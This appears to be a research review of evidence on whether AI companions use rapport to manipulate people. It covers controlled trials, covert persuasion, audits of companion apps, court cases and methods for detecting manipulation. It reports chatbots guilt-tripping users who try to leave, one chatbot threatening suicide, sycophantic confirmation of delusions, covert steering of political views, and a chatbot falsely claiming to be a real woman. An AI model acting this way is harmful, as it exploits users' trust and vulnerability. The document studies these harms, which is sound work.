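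In the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. Over the month they tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more, and by the twentieth session the gap was four points. But sadness at the end of each week's conversations kept rising, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. About 23% of participants grew sadder at parting while enjoying the AI less. The researchers estimate that giving 23 people a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one adds one person to this group.

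Gausen (2025) compared these patterns to addiction in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about AISI's research. The paper qualifies this comparison, noting that a stronger dose of an addictive drug usually deepens dependence, while the highest level of warmth produced resistance. It suggests that AI companionship may be more like an activity that crowds out better ones. Over the four weeks, the warmer versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health.

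The researchers also measured attachment by what participants did. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra pay, but 44% did it. People were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one conversation, although the researchers had not randomly assigned them to the two studies. On average, participants said goodbye to the warmer versions no more often than to the colder ones. This is evidence against the idea that a warm manner makes people do small things for an AI, though people may say goodbye just to be polite.

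Giving the AI memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it, or on their health, and it had little effect on attachment. People rated how well the AI remembered them at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. They also thought the warmer, relationship-seeking versions remembered more, even when those versions had no memory.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Tailored to you* that changes in how close people felt to an AI depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. In their five-day trial at Google DeepMind, 992 people talked with a model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. Some used a version with no information about them, while others used one that could draw on earlier conversations or on a long survey they had filled in. The comparison between versions is sound, but the trial had no comparison group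 for the effect of repeated use because everyone used the AI for all five days.

Both results are evidence against the idea that a chatbot needs a detailed record of someone's life to build closeness with them. They are weaker evidence on whether it could use such a record to persuade them. Fiona's fraudster needed to know about her savings and her hopes of moving to France to decide what to ask her for, though not to make her feel close to him.

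Kirk's trial did measure attitudes and behaviour that the AI tried to influence. In each policy debate the AI argued for the policy, and participants rated their support before and after. Every week they also discussed a moral dilemma, whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, and whether to continue with the study. Because the researchers assigned the AI's warmth at random, these tasks could show whether a warm AI gets larger donations than a cold one after weeks of contact. The researchers kept those results for a separate paper.

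The belief changes the paper reports are about AI itself. After a month with relationship-seeking versions, people were 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. A single conversation had no such effect. The increase is relevant to the worry that the public might campaign to keep a dangerous model running, since people may object more to switching off something they think can suffer. However, most participants still thought AI was not conscious.

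Warmth alone may not have produced these effects. In separate tests, the steering vector also raised the model's sycophancy score from 37% to 89%, across a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used. People may have grown attached to the AI because it agreed with them rather than because it was friendly.

### Agreement and advice

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, varied how much an AI agreed with users while giving each version the same instructions about tone. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, or had no AI to talk to.

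In a three-week trial, people who talked to an agreeable AI felt more understood than those who talked to a neutral one, and the feeling grew over time even though the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations. They were also more inclined to act on its advice. By the end, they were almost as willing to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The effect of agreement itself was modest, about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

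The greater willingness to act on advice is weaker evidence of influence than it appears, because an AI that endorses a user's plans will tend to recommend what the user already wanted to do. A manipulator eventually has to get the user to do something they didn't already want to do, and the AI in this trial had no such aim. After weeks of agreement, users might be more receptive to advice that departs from their plans, or the change might make them suspicious.

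The trial is more informative about whether an AI could weaken the relationships that protect people from manipulation. Participants who used the agreeable AI were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.5 versus 5.7 out of 7), but they spent just as much time with other people. In a shorter experiment from the same series, one conversation with an agreeable AI left people feeling less need to discuss the matter further. A user might therefore keep seeing their family but never mention an investment to them, because they had already talked it through with the chatbot.

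The result also conflicts with that of Kirk's trial, where people felt less understood as the weeks went by, whichever version they had. Participants in Kirk's trial may have been more bored, since half of them debated policy and all of them talked to the AI every weekday. The two trials also used different models, so the reason for the different results is unclear.

People may follow an AI's advice without having a long relationship with it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report a trial with 2,302 participants, a representative sample of the UK population. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked them two weeks later, and 60% said they had followed the advice even when the problem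 was severe and the stakes were high.

That is a higher rate than the hidden AI achieved after a week of friendship, but the figures aren't comparable. These people had come for advice, the AI may have advised many of them to do what they already intended, and nobody checked whether they did it. Even an honest report of following advice to sleep more could mean only that someone went to bed early twice. To measure the AI's influence, the researchers would need to know how many people would have done the same things anyway.

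An experiment with real money gives a reason to doubt such reports. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. Participants found the AI more trustworthy and convincing than the human, and it gave them more facts, yet average donations did not differ between the three groups. An adviser might have encouraged some people to give more and others to give less, which would leave the average unchanged. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI did raise donations, but it had been told to persuade people to give.

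### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a familiar assistant could change people's opinions without telling them it was trying to. They built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial one and had American voters use it for four weeks for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for another eight weeks.

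One group kept the ordinary assistant. A second group used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. A third group kept the ordinary assistant but, at the end, had one conversation within a survey with a different chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open argument. The researchers estimate that in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

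The covert version had few opportunities to influence users' views on basic income. It brought up the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered it. Even more would have missed it if the researchers had not intervened. After five weeks, only a third had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page.

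But lack of opportunity explains only part of the gap. Among people whom the argument reached, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's. People whose usual topics gave the assistant more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with few openings, but they didn't change their minds any more than the others did. The arguments were also shorter, with sentences that named basic income totaling about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. This fits the earlier finding that people respond to dense information, which is hard to slip into a chat about something else.

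Everyone had the same four weeks to get used to the assistant, so the experiment can't rule out that rapport helps an AI persuade people. Velez and colleagues did not compare a covert argument from a familiar chatbot with the same argument from an unfamiliar one.

The assistant probably didn't build much rapport either. Trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks, about what one might expect from getting used to a useful tool. The covert argument moved people who already trusted the assistant by 0.060 standard deviations and those who did not by 0.021. The difference is consistent with rapport helping, but it could easily be chance (p = 0.38), and people who trust an assistant may be easier to persuade for other reasons.

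The covert campaign's total effect was 0.034 standard deviations, so familiarity can't have contributed much more than that in this setting unless something else about the assistant pushed opinion the other way.

A smaller test during the familiarisation period shows that the assistant could change minds when a topic was certain to come up. In the third week, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with it. Some used a version that favoured social media, and the rest used a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. This is five times the effect of the eight-week campaign with the same assistant, and it came from a single task.

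Users exposed to the covert campaign were slightly more likely than others to consider the assistant biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. Their trust in it did not detectably fall. A company that ran such a campaign might lose some customers, though perhaps not the ones most attached to its chatbot.

### Why the results differ

The trials' results differ widely, partly because their requests and circumstances differed. The table compares the trials that measured a change in opinion or an action the AI had requested or advised. It leaves out the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, in which the adviser did not push everyone towards the same choice.

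| Trial | What the AI sought or advised | What people knew | How the subject came up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gressel and colleagues | Installing an app | Thought the AI was a person | The AI asked everyone on day seven | 46% installed it |
| Velez and colleagues, covert campaign | A change of view on basic income | Knew it was an AI, but not its aim | Only when a conversation offered an opening | 0.034 standard deviations |
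| Velez and colleagues, social media task | A better opinion of social media | Knew it was an AI, but not its aim | Researchers paid people to discuss it | 0.168 standard deviations |
| Velez and colleagues, open argument | A change of view on basic income | Knew it was an AI, and it argued openly | Researchers arranged the conversation | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Following personal advice | Knew it was an AI | People discussed a personal problem | 75% said they followed it |

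The three results from Velez and colleagues seem to differ largely because of how the subject came up. The assistant had more effect when researchers made sure that people would discuss the subject than when it had to wait for a chance to raise it. A companion chatbot would more easily find chances to pursue many of the goals its maker might have. At the end of any conversation, it could ask the user to stay or offer to remember more for a monthly fee. Political persuasion is harder to work into small talk, so the covert campaign is better evidence about propaganda than about selling.

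The kind of request may matter too. Installing an app is a favour to whoever asks, unlike changing one's view of basic income. If rapport increases favours more than it changes opinions, as the experiments on people suggested, the results of the app trial and the covert campaign don't contradict each other. But the app trial is too small to provide strong evidence.

The effect of disclosure is harder to assess because the trials also differed in other ways. One volunteer in the trial by Gressel and colleagues had suspected the AI and asked about it, but accepted its excuse. After the reveal, the volunteer wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real". People may feel they owe a favour to a friend but not to a program, so an AI that admitted what it was might have got fewer installations. But people in the advice trial knew they were talking to an AI, and most said they followed its suggestions.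 Perhaps knowing matters less when the advice seems to benefit the user, as a fake investment would also seem to do.

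## Deployed chatbots: app audits, user records and court cases

Deployed chatbots are better evidence than trials of what people encounter, because the company and its users, rather than researchers, decide what the chatbot steers people toward. But it is usually harder to tell what effect a deployed chatbot had, because nobody knows what its users would have done without it.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

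Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, as they would to a person. The goodbye gives a company that wants longer conversations an obvious chance to keep them talking. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026) summarises a study of this moment by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues.

The researchers used a GPT model to play the user in short chats on six companion apps. After four exchanges they sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each app, and two people then judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

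| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

One version of the study puts the overall share at 37%, excluding Flourish, an app meant to support mental health. Including Flourish lowers it to 31%. Another version gives 43%. Excluding Chai as well as Flourish from these counts also gives 43%, which may explain the difference, though there could be another reason for the change.

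The manipulative replies used six tactics. The most common, found in about a third of them, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, pressed the user to answer a question, or hinted at something the user would miss. Some described physically holding the user back, and a few carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye.

The audit measures the apps' tendency to give these replies, but it can't establish that the companies wanted them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a clingy character may be clingy because its creator wrote it that way.

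To test whether the tactics work, the researchers built a companion on GPT-4 and had 1,161 people chat with it for 15 minutes. The participants then sent a farewell and got either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies copied from the apps. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table gives the averages from both experiments.

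| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| User is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Chatbot needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

The researchers describe the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement. The increase is in the number of messages, and it is so large partly because people wrote almost nothing after a plain goodbye. Measured by time, the most effective reply kept people in the conversation for less than a minute and a half longer.

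After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt. Curiosity helped to explain why people stayed when the chatbot hinted that it had more to say. Anger helped to explain the extra messages people sent after each of the five manipulative replies, but not the extra time they stayed. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. The evidence about feelings is weaker than the evidence that the replies worked, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings, and asked about the feelings only after the chat ended.

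De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting manipulation through fear of missing out. In the experiment where participants only read the exchange, they rated the reply that used this tactic as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, but were no more inclined to leave the app. A company that tested replies only for their effect on conversation length and cancellations would therefore probably choose the fear-of-missing-out reply.

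There is little sign that any of this depended on rapport. The audit's simulated users had exchanged only four messages with the chatbot, and the participants had used theirs for only 15 minutes. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked just as well after five minutes as after 15.

The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people answered a manipulative reply. In 43% of them the person was polite to the chatbot, and some reassured it, even though three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. People seem to extend ordinary courtesy to a chatbot they barely know, but that takes a minute and doesn't mean they would make a large sacrifice for it.

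The participants had also not chosen to leave. The researchers told them to say goodbye during a paid study, when they had nothing in particular to get back to. Someone with a train to catch might ignore the hint. On the other hand, the researchers point out that guilt may need a real relationship to work, and nobody in these experiments had one.

### Partners of several months

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had begun a romance with an AI companion when they were 18 to 25 years old. The relationships had lasted from about a month to two years. Thirteen of the participants also shared excerpts from their chats in a diary exercise. Six had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, so the findings are not only about companion apps.

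Some of these accounts involve guilt. One woman told her companion every morning that she loved him, and the chatbot repeatedly asked whether she meant it. When another participant mentioned being tired of studying, his companion replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. Participants said they felt obliged to look after their companions, much as Regan's students apparently felt obliged after accepting a Coke.

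Some companions also made it harder to leave. One woman who had decided to delete Replika after an exam began to doubt the decision during the farewell conversation. When another woman tried to end a relationship with a possessive character on Character.AI, the character threatened suicide. She told the researchers she was now afraid to try another AI relationship.

The clearest link to money came from a woman who said her AI boyfriend would get angry and block her until she won him back. Her app limited the number of free messages per day, and the arguments used them up quickly. "Then you have to pay for more," she said. If her account is accurate, she was paying to repair a relationship, much as some of Whitty's interviewees did when a fraudster threatened to break up with them.

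Companions could also influence what people did offline. A woman who felt lonely on a trip sent her companion a photograph of where she was. It recommended a nearby Hunan restaurant, saying it had eaten there on a business trip, and she later found the place. She knew the story was invented but still felt less lonely. The episode was harmless, but it suggests that people can act on what a companion tells them even when they know it is fictional.

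Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design AI companions to retain users, and call such features relationship-based deceptive patterns. Their evidence that the behaviour exists is stronger than their evidence that companies designed it. Another user created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a fictional man with a mental illness. A general-purpose assistant may also act jealous when a user asks it to play a jealous boyfriend, even if its maker never planned this.

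The study also can't show how common this behavior is. It had only 16 participants, who chose which parts of their chats to share. Chen and Hiniker recruited through online forums and contacted some people who had already posted about their relationships. Some companions were less possessive than these examples suggest. When the Replika user said she wanted to go out and talk to people, the chatbot replied that this might be good for her, but added that she would always have it.

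### Agreement with extremists

A companion that always takes the user's side could do more damage if the user has begun to hate someone. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026), in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, tested this for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism. They sent ten chatbots scripted messages expressing antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants. The scripts imitated someone first encountering extremist ideas, then someone who already held them, and finally someone moving towards action. The researchers rated about 1,800 replies for risk.

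Arya, a chatbot from the fringe platform Gab, gave most of the high-risk replies, producing them 162 times out of 180. Mainstream chatbots did so about once in every 30 replies, and more than half of their replies challenged or redirected the user. In these results, a chatbot's developer and purpose evidently matter far more than its friendliness.

Within the mainstream group, however, companions were riskier than general-purpose chatbots and more likely to offer uncritical or emotional validation. This fits the finding by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher that models trained to be warmer agree more with false beliefs. Average risk among mainstream chatbots also rose over a conversation, from 1.6 to 2.1 on a five-point scale, though it remained low. Claude was the only model that consistently calmed conversations down.

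No extremist took part in these tests, so they measure only what chatbots say, not whether anyone becomes more extreme. The companions may also have run on different underlying models from the general-purpose chatbots, so their warmth might not explain the difference. The chatbots mostly endorsed ideas that the scripted user had already brought up, whereas a recruiter also has to introduce new ones. The most common kind of harm was validating conspiracy theories.

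### A week of real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar patterns among real users. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read and rated the conversations, and the researchers saw summaries.

The researchers looked for what they call situational disempowerment, in which a person ends up with false beliefs, judges things by values that aren't their own, or acts against their own values. Transcripts seldom show what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for these outcomes. For example, a chatbot confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counts as severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality.

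The most common kind of severe disempowerment potential occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Milder cases were much more common in some areas. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of conversations about software.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720 in this sample) and that users had acted against their values in 0.018% (roughly 270).

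The researchers expected disempowerment to be more likely when a user was attached to the AI, treated it as an authority, depended on it to get through the day, or was in a vulnerable state. They thought an attached user might put pleasing the AI ahead of their own interests. A severely attached user might say they no longer know who they are without the AI. Attachment this severe was rare, but it occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

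Among conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, signs of actual harm became more common as attachment increased. Attachment and treating the AI as an authority had the strongest associations of the four factors. This is the best large-scale evidence that emotional bonds and harm occur together in ordinary use, but it doesn't show that the bonds caused the harm. A crisis may lead someone both to cling to a chatbot and to believe strange things, and a very long conversation gives a user more time to express both affection and regret.

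The rates could be too low or too high. Sharma and colleagues think they probably undercounted actual harm, since a person who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so. But severe cases are so rare that even a small share of false alarms could greatly inflate their rate. If the model rating the conversations wrongly marked just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. In validation tests, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one severity level of a human's, which doesn't rule out that many errors.

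The summaries also describe Claude giving users what they asked for, rather than steering them towards a goal. Most often, users brought a belief and looked for confirmation, and Claude supplied it with words like "CONFIRMED". Others asked what to text a romantic interest and sent the answer word for word. Users tended to like this. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than usual.

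### Four cases

Even at rates this low, individual disasters can still happen, and some have reached the courts or the news. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle. He was armed and said he had come to kill the Queen. In the preceding weeks he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika chatbot called Sarai, which he thought of as a girlfriend. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and it called his plan wise.

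Chail pleaded guilty, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, to begin in a psychiatric hospital. Prosecutors said he wanted revenge for a massacre by British troops in India in 1919. He had looked for jobs that would bring him near the royal family before he created Sarai, and the judge found that he had acted on homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic. The chatbot seems to have encouraged a plan he already had, but it is impossible to say whether he would have gone through with it alone.

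In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. Her complaint says he had become dependent on the app's characters, one of which professed love for him, and that the company had designed the product to create this dependence. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to go ahead. At that stage a court assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a case. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court ruled on whether the chatbot contributed to his death. According to Karpas, lawmakers in nearly every US state introduced bills on chatbot safety in the two years to August 2026.

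Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke, chatted on Facebook Messenger with a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie". Reuters reported in August 2025 that the chatbot had flirted with him, repeatedly assured him it was a real woman, and invited him to an address in New York. He set out to meet it in March 2025, had an accident on the way and died a few days later.

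Of the four cases, this one most directly connects a chatbot's request to what a person did. It is weaker evidence about the effect of closeness, because the exchange was only about a thousand words long and he went because he believed there was someone to meet. A notice at the top of the chat identified the messages as AI-generated, but the character contradicted it. Michal Luria, who studies chatbots at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that very few users are unaware that they are talking to an AI. This man had a cognitive impairment, which left him less protected than most. Nobody has shown that Meta or the model had any purpose in inviting him. The character was written to flirt, and the invitation may have been a continuation of the flirting.

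The last case involved many more people and no deaths. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend or partner. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. In January 2026 it announced that it would withdraw the model again. Users campaigned again, but the company went ahead in February.

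This is the closest case so far to the danger described at the start, in which people's feelings for a model make it harder for its developer to switch it off. GPT-4o stayed available for about six more months. Nobody has shown that it tried to bring this about, and it didn't need to, because users who missed it organised the campaign themselves. Attachment wasn't their only motive, since some had built their work around the model or thought it wrote better. The pressure also had limits, because OpenAI still withdrew the model a second time. By then it had a newer product to sell and said that few people still used the old one. The withdrawal would have been harder if most customers had felt as the campaigners did.

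### Is it attachment?

Users also feel distress at losing chatbots other than GPT-4o. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study that found some users grieve when a companion gets a new personality. This is attachment in the looser sense used here, and Kirk and colleagues measured something similar in their month-long trial.

Psychologists disagree about whether users' bonds with chatbots count as attachment in the strict sense. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers found that people can form meaningful bonds with them, but that the studies do not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They place users on a wide spectrum of involvement. De Freitas, whose argument the HBS AI Institute summarises, however,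 thinks attachment theory is the right framework for these relationships.

The review is a good reason not to describe heavy users as addicts, or to assume that they are attached to a chatbot as a child is to a parent. But the chatbot may still influence them. The woman who paid to make up with her AI boyfriend had a reason to pay whether or not psychologists would classify the bond as attachment. The strength of the bond may matter more for larger sacrifices. If most users' bonds are mild, a company could use them to sell subscriptions but would probably struggle to turn users against their families.

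### Where is the mass persuasion?

If AI changes minds as well in public life as it does in experiments, its effects should be visible by now. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for them and found almost none. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending. Effective Republican messaging should have produced a late swing towards Republicans, but polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by around four points.

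Some campaigns also had chatbots text voters. In one, 1.7% of the people contacted replied, and 10% to 20% of those kept the conversation going for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand people contacted. OpenAI's first report on groups using its models for propaganda covered five foreign influence operations. None had found a real audience, and several had AI write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

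Tadepalli's explanation is that participants in experiments already give the AI their attention, which persuaders otherwise have to win. They have agreed to a long conversation and treat the AI as a trustworthy source, whereas a voter can ignore a text message. The eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, in which covert arguments about basic income had very little effect, supports this explanation. Like Tadepalli, Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubts that AI yet out-persuades professionals outside the lab, but finds its persuasive ability much harder to assess than its skill at mathematics or cybersecurity.

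Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, so a four-point error in the Democrats' favour could hide a small Republican gain from advertising. Advertisements made with AI are still advertisements, so they are weak evidence about conversation. OpenAI's first report is from 2024, when models were much less capable. But if AI had been changing large numbers of votes, someone would probably have noticed, and the campaigns admitted that their AI advertisements were not very effective.

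Tadepalli limits the argument to politics and social media, and it applies less well to companion apps, whose users already give the chatbot their attention. Influence would also be harder to see there. Anyone can compare an election result with the polls, but if a companion persuaded lonely people to spend $20 a month more than they wanted to, the evidence would be in the company's sales records and in private conversations.

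## Detecting rapport-based influence in transcripts

Someone who reads a user's private conversations might still miss manipulation, because every message leading up to it can be harmless. In an invented example, a chatbot asks a recently divorced woman in the first week whether she managed to eat after a long day at work. In the second week, it tells her that she looks after everyone else and deserves looking after too. In the third, it asks what worries her about growing older, and she says she is afraid of running out of money. On day 24, it writes: "I keep thinking about what you said about money. I know a service that could help. Shall we set it up together tonight?"

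The chatbot's 24 days of conversation were kind and useful if the service is a free pensions helpline, but they were preparation for fraud if it is a fake trading platform. The two transcripts differ only in the service, so even a careful reader could not tell them apart from the first three weeks.

### Checking one message at a time

Many developers run a chatbot's messages through an automatic filter that checks for content such as threats, hate speech or help with crime. Gressel and colleagues, who ran the week-long friendship trial, also tested whether three of these filters would detect romance-baiting. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long dialogues between a scammer and a victim, with 30 to 50 messages a day. The dialogues covered how the scammer made contact and built trust, and stopped before the scammer asked for money. Three experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the dialogues for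 realism.

The researchers ran every message through Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective, and counted a dialogue as flagged if any message set off the filter. They did the same for two other kinds of scam and for ordinary chats.

| Dialogues (250 of each) | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Google Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
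| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| E-commerce scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The researchers inspected the flagged romance-baiting dialogues and found that every flag was a mistake. OpenAI's filter, for example, had classed a fond remark about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. The researchers therefore put the real detection rate at 0.0% for all three filters.

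Their explanation is that OpenAI's and Google's filters look for toxic language, which scammers of any kind can avoid. Llama Guard also looks for signs of crime, so it caught the tax scams, which make urgent threats. But the trust-building stages of romance-baiting consist of friendly, supportive talk, which contains nothing Llama Guard looks for.

The 0.0% detection rate makes the filters look worse than they are, because these dialogues did not yet contain any fraud. To catch them, a filter would have had to flag affection itself. The test also left out the kind of detector Gressel and colleagues recommend, which would check a whole conversation for a pattern such as fast-growing intimacy followed by talk of money.

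OpenAI's 18.8% suggests another weakness of checking messages one at a time, which is that false alarms add up over long conversations. A week of dialogue came to roughly 280 messages. If a filter's errors are random, wrongly flagging one message in 1,300 is enough to flag nearly a fifth of conversations that long. The people who talk to a chatbot most would set off the most false alarms.

### How a model grades a transcript

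Researchers who want to measure friendliness or clinginess rather than block them usually have a language model grade the chatbot's replies. They write a rubric that defines each behaviour and what counts as an example of it. The grading model receives the rubric, the user's message and the chatbot's reply, and returns a label or a score. It can grade far more replies than people could, but it may misread the rubric or favour models from its own developer.

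To check a grading model, researchers compare its labels with those people give to a sample of the same replies. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used three grading models and three human annotators, who labelled 1,680 examples. One behaviour they labelled was user retention, defined as trying to foster a sense of friendship that could lead to more use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with people on this label 81% of the time.

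Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It is 0 when two graders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Here chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time, so kappa was (0.81 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.62. The other two grading models scored 0.66 and 0.72, which is fairly good agreement but still leaves many disagreements.

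Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare behaviours. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched people on 89% of the labels for sycophancy, but its kappa was only 0.27. Few replies were sycophantic, and manipulation through rapport is probably even rarer. When a behaviour is rare, a grader that nearly always answers "no" will agree with people most of the time while missing the cases it is meant to find.

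A high kappa also can't show that the rubric describes anything harmful, because people and a model could agree perfectly about which replies are friendly without identifying which ones are manipulative.

### Scores for friendliness

DarkBench found user retention in 77% of replies on average, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. All 14 models it tested are now old. The prompts also invited the behaviour. In one, the user describes a terrible day, has nobody to talk to and "could really use a friend right now". Most people would answer that warmly, so the 77% doesn't measure how often these models tried to befriend someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet.

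The trend over time may be more informative than any single score. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports a test of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, alongside the month-long trial. Each model answered the same 100 prompts once, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21), and the rise spanned many developers. These single replies show how a model opens a conversation, but not what it does with a user's trust weeks later.

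In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) read Reddit posts by people who had grown close to a chatbot and identified 31 behaviours, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. They had language models write 368 prompts based on these behaviours, then used a model to grade each reply for traits that reinforce companionship and traits that limit it. The reinforcing traits were agreeing too readily, claiming human qualities, prolonging the conversation, and presenting the AI as better than human company. The limiting traits included suggesting that the user talk to a friend or a professional.

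All four models that Kaffee and colleagues tested, which dated from 2025 or earlier, showed more reinforcing than limiting traits, but their weaknesses differed. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to say that it was not a person when users expressed love or friendship, but among the least likely to set any limits when they disclosed loneliness or grief. OpenAI's o3-mini set more limits in response to those disclosures. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken just when users are most vulnerable. Presenting the AI as better than other people, the reinforcing trait most like a fraudster's or recruiter's attempts to isolate a target, was the least common.

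Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, applied INTIMA's rubric to eight models, including the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. For a human baseline, they also scored people who had given emotional support in a public collection of typed conversations. All eight models scored higher than the people for agreeing with the user and for prolonging the conversation. Results for isolating the user were mixed, and at least one model scored lower than the people.

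Part of this gap may come from reply length. Kaffee and colleagues found that longer replies receive more labels of every kind, and chatbots tend to write more than people do in chat. The comparison still weakens the argument that these rubrics merely penalise ordinary kindness, because the human supporters were kind too.

### Warmth without dependence

A warm reply can still encourage the user to turn to other people. In *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, Chen (2026) tried to measure whether replies encourage dependence, separately from their warmth, on a scale from 0 to 6. A reply that comforts a user and suggests messaging her sister scores near 0, while an equally warm reply that tells her nobody else understands her scores near 6. Chen first tested the grading models on curt replies that encouraged dependence and affectionate replies that discouraged it, and confirmed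 that the models could ignore tone.

Chen's scale flagged a reply that a more general rating missed. Under pressure from a user who feared abandonment, a model promised to be available unconditionally. Graders gave the reply full marks for emotional security, but it scored 4 on Chen's scale.

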